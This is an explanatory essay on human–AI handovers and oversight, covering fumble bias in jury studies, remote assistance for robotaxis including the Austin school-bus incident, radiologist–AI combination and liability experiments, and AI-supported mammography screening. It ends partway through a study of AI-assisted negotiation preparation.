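Avery, a legal scholar, ran two experiments to test whether people blame human operators too much for harm that follows a handover from a machine. The participants, all eligible for jury service, assigned fault for a semi-autonomous car crash in one experiment and for a racially biased bail decision made with the help of an algorithm in the other.

The participants put most of the fault on the person, even when the handover had left her with little chance of acting competently. Avery calls this "fumble bias". The result was similar whether Avery asked about fault, cause, blame or legal liability. When one person handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally, so the handover itself does not explain the bias. They also assigned more fault to those they considered more capable of moral judgment.

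The correlation with moral capacity suggests an explanation but does not prove it. An experiment also cannot fully reproduce a trial like Benavides, in which jurors heard rival experts and deliberated for about seven hours. McGee's 67% share of the blame is poor evidence of fumble bias, because he did not face an impossible handover. He had a clear view of the intersection, and most people would have blamed him heavily if he had been driving an ordinary car.

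Avery expected that technology companies might have an advantage in the first cases to reach court, but the Miami jury punished Tesla severely. In his final study, teaching participants about the difficulties of handovers partly reduced the bias, and he suggests that judges include this information in jury instructions. Cummings's testimony about complacency may have had a similar effect in Miami.

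## Robotaxis and their remote human helpers

The cars in Key Largo and Tempe each had a person in the driver's seat who could brake. Many robotaxis have nobody in that seat, but the companies that run them employ people in distant offices to help the software in ambiguous situations. In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice without steering or braking it. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to that of a dispatcher advising a truck driver. The largest American robotaxi company is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

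### How a Waymo gets advice

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones, where the software cannot determine which lane is closed. The car sends a question, and Waymo's system assigns it to an available human agent trained in that type of request. The agent sees a 3D picture of what the car has detected and live video from its exterior cameras, which she can rewind. She answers the question or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path. The software checks her advice against the sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one Waymo video, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

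The software stays in control while the agent thinks, and it usually resolves the problem before she replies. Her answer takes seconds on average. She then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. Because she never watches one car for long, the job avoids much of the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. But she joins each situation partway through, as the captain of Flight 447 did.

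A remote helper who takes a few seconds to respond is too slow to prevent a collision. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had walked out quickly between two vehicles near a school. The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. A remote agent called 911 afterwards and later directed the car to the curb. Waymo told NHTSA that the child's injuries were minor. The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school.

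### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla's remote agents can also drive the car themselves. Tesla called this a last resort in a March 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance. An agent can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

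Tesla's speed limit has not prevented crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator drove a robotaxi up a curb and into a metal fence in July 2025, and that an operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph in January 2026. At 9 mph, a car covers 13 feet a second. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return, the car travels more than six feet during those delays, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts. Tesla has not disclosed its actual delays.

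Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second matters little when the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer a question.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Half of its agents worked in the Philippines. The agents don't watch the cars, and some cars are parked at any given time, so the ratio is less alarming than it may seem.

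The ratio also does not show that the cars rarely need help. If an answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents can give 8,400 answers an hour. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour, so the agents could keep up even if each car needed an answer every three miles. The cars may need help far less often than that.

The average number of busy agents also doesn't show how high demand can surge. If questions arrive independently and keep 40 agents busy on average, the number busy will typically vary by about √40, or six, so 70 agents will nearly always be enough. That calculation fails when something makes many cars send questions at once.

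On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a remote agent a request for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or longer, and that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency services. If 1,500 cars each sent one request at the same moment, and 70 agents spent 30 seconds on each, the last car would wait almost 11 minutes.

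Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may also have contributed, or that the cars may have rejected everything the agents proposed. He adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so it mattered which car got help first.

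Waymo responded with more automation. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars no longer need human confirmation at dark traffic lights. Waymo introduced these confirmations when it had fewer cars, and they had become a bottleneck. Removing them makes sense because the software already had a rule for dark lights, but it will not help in an emergency that Waymo has not foreseen.

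The outage also created work for people Waymo does not employ. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that Waymo apologised and agreed with the city that emergency crews were moving too many stalled cars. Missy Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert in the Benavides trial, told Reuters that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operators (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

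### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and the table combines them with the companies' letters.

| Company | Where agents work | Driving licence | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not disclosed |
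| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Philippine for agents there | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | US | At worst 333 |

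No federal rule limits these delays. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Several companies said their cars would pull over if they lost contact with an agent.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote agents help their cars. Waymo and May Mobility also declined to describe any incidents that remote assistance had contributed to, saying this was confidential business information. Motional said remote assistance had not contributed to any crashes or near misses involving its cars.

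Waymo argued that a raw count of requests would reveal little about its software because most requests need no answer. This is a good reason to publish how many answers the cars acted on and how many of those were wrong. Motional volunteered that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. That suggests the software has improved at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the cars need less help overall.

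Markey objected most strongly to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, whose licences do not show that they know American traffic law. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules, retrains them every six months and gives the most complex work to a team in the United States. It would be reasonable to test agents on American rules if they answer questions about American roads. But an agent in Michigan made the error that Markey uses in his report to challenge the companies.

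### The school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights and stop signs. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus but drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software update that August, which changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. The software is designed to keep the car out of the way of buses, and after the update it sometimes wrongly calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations from this fault. It finished installing a fix on 17 November and later declared a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

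The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the next failure, which included a human step. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.

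The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus, and the agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and he argued that this case casts doubt on the claim. The case refutes a broad version of it, but Waymo had made the narrower claim that its software can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the sensors can show that the path is blocked. But when the software asks an agent whether a bus's signals are on because it is unsure, it may have little evidence to overrule the answer.

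Markey also asked whether the agent had seen outdated video. A 150-millisecond delay is an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A longer interruption is possible, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### How the question shaped the answer

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could therefore mean that the agent had not recognised the bus or that she had missed the lights, and these mistakes need different remedies. She also could not tell from the wording that a "No" might send the car past the bus. "Should the car stay stopped?" would have made this clear.

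The video may also have misled her. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what was on her screen, but passing cars could have hidden the stop arms for a moment, and seeing four drivers ignore the bus might have led her to think its signals were off. Being able to rewind helps only if she takes the time. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, so they have some reason to answer quickly, as Amazon pickers do. It is unknown whether time pressure affected this answer.

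The software could have allowed for such mistakes. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on, and agents answer this type of question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1%. Even if the software had initially put that chance at 50%, one "No" would lower it only to 5%. A second "No" from another agent would lower it to about 0.3%, provided the two didn't err for the same reason, such as a blocked camera view. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one person's answer is weak grounds for leaving a safe position. The car could also have waited until the bus drove away.

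### Who answers for the wrong advice

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Waymo's software has formal authority because it can reject any advice from the remote agent. But the agent has real authority when the software cannot settle a question and acts on the agent's answer. Waymo says the software is always in control, which is accurate about the steering and brakes but understates how much the agent decided in Austin.

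The agent is responsible for a wrong answer, but Waymo wrote the question and decided that a single "No" would be enough. It also owns the cars and trains the agents, so it cannot shift the blame to a customer, as Tesla tried to do with McGee. Waymo could have prevented the failure in several ways, so there is no responsibility gap. British law goes further by providing for licensed operators that must answer for driverless cars.

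Inside the company, the agent could still become a moral crumple zone. Waymo says it imposes "instant decertification for mistakes", and agents must retrain before they return to live work. This gives them a reason to be careful, but retraining one agent doesn't change the question the next one will face. Aurora says it investigates how an error happened and may then change its tools or procedures. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations, though it can also dismiss agents who keep making errors.

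Regulators have so far dealt with Waymo, not with individual agents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district has recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of the period.

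The November 2025 fix changed how the software weighs blocking a bus against staying put, but it could not correct an agent's mistaken report that the signals were off. It therefore matters how many of the later violations followed an agent's answer. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also examining an incident on 25 March. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the agency's final report will probably take 12 to 24 months.

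### The safety record

Waymo told Markey that over its cars' first 127 million miles without a driver, they had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than people driving in the same areas. Fortune (2026) gives 91% for these crashes and 80% for crashes with any injury. These are the company's own comparisons, but the difference is so large that moderate errors in the method would not remove it.

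Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to say much about deaths alone. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die, or one for every 80 million miles, so average drivers would have had only one or two deaths over the same distance. The figures are also getting old, because at four million miles a week Waymo covers another 127 million in about 32 weeks.

Crash statistics measure the software and its remote helpers together, so they cannot show how much the helpers contribute. They also leave out failures that hurt nobody, such as robotaxis blocking streets or passing school buses. Human drivers are a low standard for behavior around school buses, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were all ordinary passenger cars.

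There is less evidence for other fleets. Nuro reports no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles, but that is too few miles to conclude much about serious crashes. Fortune describes Tesla's robotaxi record as worse than that of human drivers. Tesla's more favorable figure, one crash per 6.36 million miles, comes from cars supervised by a person, so it is not evidence about driverless cars.

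### Rules for remote helpers

Federal law sets no general standard for remote assistance. California has training requirements, which Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it follows. An industry group published a best-practice guide in 2023, and in 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo complied with it. The wrong answer in Austin came after that finding. An audit of training and procedures can't guarantee that every answer is right, so regulators would also need to know the error rate on questions where a mistake could hurt someone.

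In July 2026 the US government was working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That month regulators also cleared Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years (Funk, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). In its March 2026 letter to Markey, Zoox said that a federal exemption it already held expressly allowed remote assistance and required training and reporting.

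Removing the steering wheel makes it harder for someone at the scene to take over from the remote helper. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that a police officer climbed into a Waymo after a shooting in Austin and drove it into a parking garage. He first needed nearly a minute, and the company's help, to switch it to manual control. In a car with no steering wheel, he would have had to wait for the software, a remote agent or a tow truck to move it.

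## Radiology: when adding AI to a doctor helps, and when it does not

In a Waymo, software controls the car and a person sometimes advises it. In radiology the roles are usually reversed, with software offering a reading of the scan and a doctor making the diagnosis. In a large experiment, this advice made some diagnoses better and others worse, with no gain on average, even though the doctors were free to disregard it. AI did better in a Swedish breast-screening trial, where it also determined how many doctors would read each X-ray.

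### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several abnormalities. Radiologists usually also see the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can help them distinguish between conditions that look alike on an X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus if the patient has had pneumonia, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which can be a sign of cancer.

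Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the history added, and with both. Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. A radiologist who spotted something the specialists had missed would count as wrong. The main results held when the researchers tried other standards, such as leaving out cases the specialists were unsure about.

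The AI scored 0.85 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88, so the two together could have been more accurate than the AI alone.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Their average accuracy did not improve when they saw the AI's probabilities, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's, closing 18% of the gap. A case took them 2.8 minutes on average, and the AI added about 4% to that time. The clinical history did help, reducing their average error by 4%.

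The average showed no improvement because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Lack of effort probably does not explain these results, because offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

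### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The AI also gives 30%. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should now be more worried than either number suggests, because two separate pieces of evidence have each raised the chance well above 10%. The AI's evidence moves the odds from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 7, a factor of 3.86. Applying that factor to her own odds gives

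3/7 × 3.86 ≈ 1.65, or a probability of 62%

But she and the AI looked at the same X-ray. If the AI based its 30% estimate on the same faint shadow that she noticed, it adds no new information, and the right answer is still 30%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists actually combine the two, using the formula

ln(final odds) = b × ln(AI factor) + d × ln(own odds)

A person who handles independent evidence correctly has b = d = 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI much too little weight. The formula also fitted their answers best when the researchers calculated the AI factor as if its evidence were independent. In the example, these estimates give final odds of about 0.67, or a probability of 40%, whatever lies behind the AI's number:

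| What lies behind the AI's 30% | Correct probability | Radiologist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent of hers | 62% | 40% |
| The same shadow she saw | 30% | 40% |
| The same shadow, which the AI usually rates higher | 18% | 40% |

(The last row assumes that, among patients with such a shadow, the AI gives this output half as often to those who have the abnormality as to those who do not.)

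The first mistake, underweighting, is the opposite of automation bias. On its own it would not make the AI harmful, because the radiologist would move in the right direction but not far enough. The second mistake can do harm, as in the last row, where she takes the AI's 30% as a warning because it is above the 10% average. For an X-ray like this one, 30% is low and should reassure her.

About 23% of the assessments fell into this wrong-direction group, where the AI increased the average error. In another 25%, where the theory predicted a benefit, the AI reduced the error by more than twice that amount. In the remaining 52%, where a radiologist could move the right way but too far, the error rose slightly. The three effects almost exactly cancel when weighted by their frequency.

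Only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust does not explain the underweighting. The researchers had shown participants fifty examples of its output, probably too few for them to learn how its errors related to their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of radiologists' data, as evidence that radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

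### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

These mistakes explain why it can be better for the doctor and the AI to work separately. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who had seen its output. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Seeing the AI's output also did not save radiologists time.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between AI and radiologists for one abnormality, airspace opacity, at a cost of $10 per human reading. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Compared with sending every case to an unassisted radiologist, the most accurate division lowers the cost of errors and saves about $4.90 per case.

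This plan is harder to carry out than it sounds. An X-ray can show many abnormalities, and a radiologist who has to open the image for one of them saves little time if the AI handles another. Doctors who know they are getting only the difficult cases may also read them differently. The plan also assumes that radiologists will keep making mistakes when they combine the evidence. If training corrected those mistakes, many more cases should go to a doctor and AI together. Nobody would examine the cases that the AI decides, whereas the AI tools that US regulators approve for clinical decisions typically support a doctor.

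### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a less drastic division of work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of the same software. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks.

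*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening in 2021 and 2022. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

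| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If that means 44% fewer readings, radiologists read each mammogram 1.12 times on average instead of twice, and about one in eight went to a second radiologist.

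Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the best test of whether the lone readers missed too much. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and the result just met that condition, but it does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

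The increase in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% for the AI group. That group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel leans towards thinking the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Data on deaths over a longer period would be stronger evidence.

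MASAI succeeded where the chest X-ray experiment failed partly because the sorting did not require any radiologist to combine probabilities. It only moved the second reader's time to the highest-risk mammograms. The comparisons also differed, since Agarwal and colleagues compared one radiologist with and without AI, while MASAI compared AI support with two radiologists. MASAI did not test the AI alone or a single radiologist without AI, so it cannot show what each contributed.

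In the software study, which used data from Norway, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening found but only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second unchanged. If the older version performed the same in Sweden, a lone reader would find roughly one cancer per 1,000 low-scoring mammograms. Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies because people are poor at watching for something so rare.

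### Whether radiology is typical

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results below are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average effect of working together |
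|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two working alone did better than both together. The combination did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and did better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

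Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments show how the benefit of combining people and AI can depend on which is better alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

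The chest X-ray results fit the pattern for decision tasks in which the AI is better than most people, but they were worse than usual because radiologists did no better with the AI than alone. Only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and the small gain they showed could be due to chance. MASAI therefore supplies evidence on this approach that the earlier research largely lacked. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, ranks the evidence from breast screening and colonoscopy as the strongest that AI helps doctors with perceptual tasks.

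The AI systems in the pooled experiments are now out of date. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors to work through a case step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI reports that the system and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

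The study used 304 of the hard cases, and physicians without reference materials solved only 22% of them, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The report also cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would give such cases to specialists or a team. The objection is fair for the hard cases, but less so for the emergency ones.

These scores compare AI with doctors and do not measure how well a doctor would do with the AI's help. If the older pattern still holds, a doctor with the final say would do better than without the AI but worse than the AI alone. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which could be a better test if it includes doctors who use the system.

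Even when AI is stronger, people can improve the result if a formula combines their answers with the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and AI made different errors. This agrees with the 0.88 that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for a combined score on chest X-rays. Doctors' knowledge is useful in both studies, but it can be wasted when doctors have to combine it with the AI's output in their heads.

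### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

A radiologist also has to consider what will happen if she rejects the AI's advice and is wrong. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 people descriptions of lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed.

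In a second experiment, the AI always found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 when the radiologist read it twice.

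| What the participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | 33% |
| The AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

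The radiologist makes the same mistake in every scenario, and the patient suffers the same harm. Yet the radiologist is much more likely to lose the case if the AI was right. This makes some sense, because a warning she dismissed is evidence that she could have done better. But a jury sees only the correct warning, not the false alarms she rightly dismissed that week.

The result gives doctors a reason to agree with AI as protection against lawsuits. Suppose a radiologist used to order a follow-up test whenever she put the chance of a bleed above 4%, because below that level the risk of a lawsuit did not justify the trouble. If a flag from the AI raises her chance of losing in court from 56% to 75%, the same reasoning lowers her threshold to 4% × 56/75 ≈ 3%. By her own estimate, at least 96% of the extra patients she sends for tests have no bleed. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors,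 said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients face anxiety and further tests, and health care becomes more expensive for everyone.

Radiologists give AI too little weight, but pressure to agree with it would be a crude correction, because it would also push them towards the AI when it is uncertain, which is when its advice did harm in the chest X-ray experiment.

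There is some evidence from real hospitals that radiologists agree with AI more over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patients' mortality. The radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned that the AI was usually right, checked less carefully, or wanted to avoid a record of disagreement. The mortality figures are reassuring but too coarse to tell these explanations apart.

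Two disclosures changed the mock verdicts, and the first was the AI's error rate. In the scenario where both the doctor and the AI missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often scans the AI calls clear contain a bleed. Bernstein believes people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that they feel more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

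The second was that the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. With two readings, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell to about the level of the no-AI scenario in the first experiment. In Holmström's terms, a recorded first reading is informative because it shows that the radiologist did her own work. It also takes time, which reduces the savings hospitals hope to get from AI. The experiment can't show whether jurors were impressed by the second look or by the independence of the first.

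These were short written cases, with no rival experts and no deliberation. Most malpractice claims end in a settlement, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The penalty for rejecting AI also appears outside radiology and outside the United States. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented a case about a chemotherapy dose to 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. All three groups considered a doctor less reasonable if she rejected AI advice that matched standard care. The German physicians' ratings, for example, fell from 6.03 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended something unusual, the ratings did not differ meaningfully between accepting and rejecting the advice. Doctors therefore seem to have less reason to follow AI to protect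 themselves from liability when its advice departs from normal practice.

### Who pays for a missed finding

For now, liability for a missed finding falls mainly on the doctor. In both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. American juries weigh the testimony of each side's experts, whereas German courts usually rely on a court-appointed expert. A radiologist who uses AI still has this duty because she makes the final decision.

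A patient can usually also sue the hospital if it employs the radiologist, because employers generally answer for their employees' negligence. The patient might separately claim that the hospital chose a poor AI system or introduced it badly, but the law on this is less settled. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, found that traditional rules place liability on clinicians and that it remains unclear how much falls on hospitals and developers. One difficulty is proving that an opaque AI system caused the error.

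*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covered the UK and Ireland in 2020, noted that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable while a doctor made the final decision. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

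The doctor's liability does not match her control over the work. The hospital decides whether she reads a scan before or after seeing the AI's result, and that order changed the mock verdicts by 22 percentage points. In a screening programme like MASAI, the organisers also decide that scans with a low AI score need only one reader. If that radiologist misses a cancer that a second might have caught, she is the obvious person to sue, although she did not choose to work alone.

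## Changing when and how AI help appears

A hospital makes an interface choice when it decides whether radiologists see the AI's result before or after reading a scan. Similarly, an AI system in office software can deliver a finished draft, answer questions one at a time, or wait until the user has formed her own view. Researchers have tested how such choices affect people's judgement, and whether making people accountable keeps them alert.

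### Preparing for a negotiation with and without AI

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of AI help with no AI. The 800 participants were adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and almost half had no negotiating experience. Each had 15 minutes to prepare to negotiate for a fictitious charity, Food Without Borders, that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. A militia commander controlled access and demanded rations for his men, but the charity's rules forbade giving the militia anything. The details were spread across 15 documents, some of them contradictory.

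The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four interfaces. "Reader" offered only the documents and a notepad. "Chatbot" added an AI assistant with access to all the documents. "AI-Prefilled" also included a preparation sheet, already completed by AI, that listed what each side wanted, where they agreed and clashed, and what deals might work, with links to the source passages. "Co-Evolving" had the same sheet, but it started empty and filled up as the participant talked to the assistant. The participant could accept or reject later changes to it.

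Participants then lost access to the documents and answered questions using their notes, chats and sheets. Two professional negotiators had listed the points that good answers should include, and an AI model checked how many of them each participant covered.

| | Reader | Chatbot | AI-Prefilled | Co-Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of points covered | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
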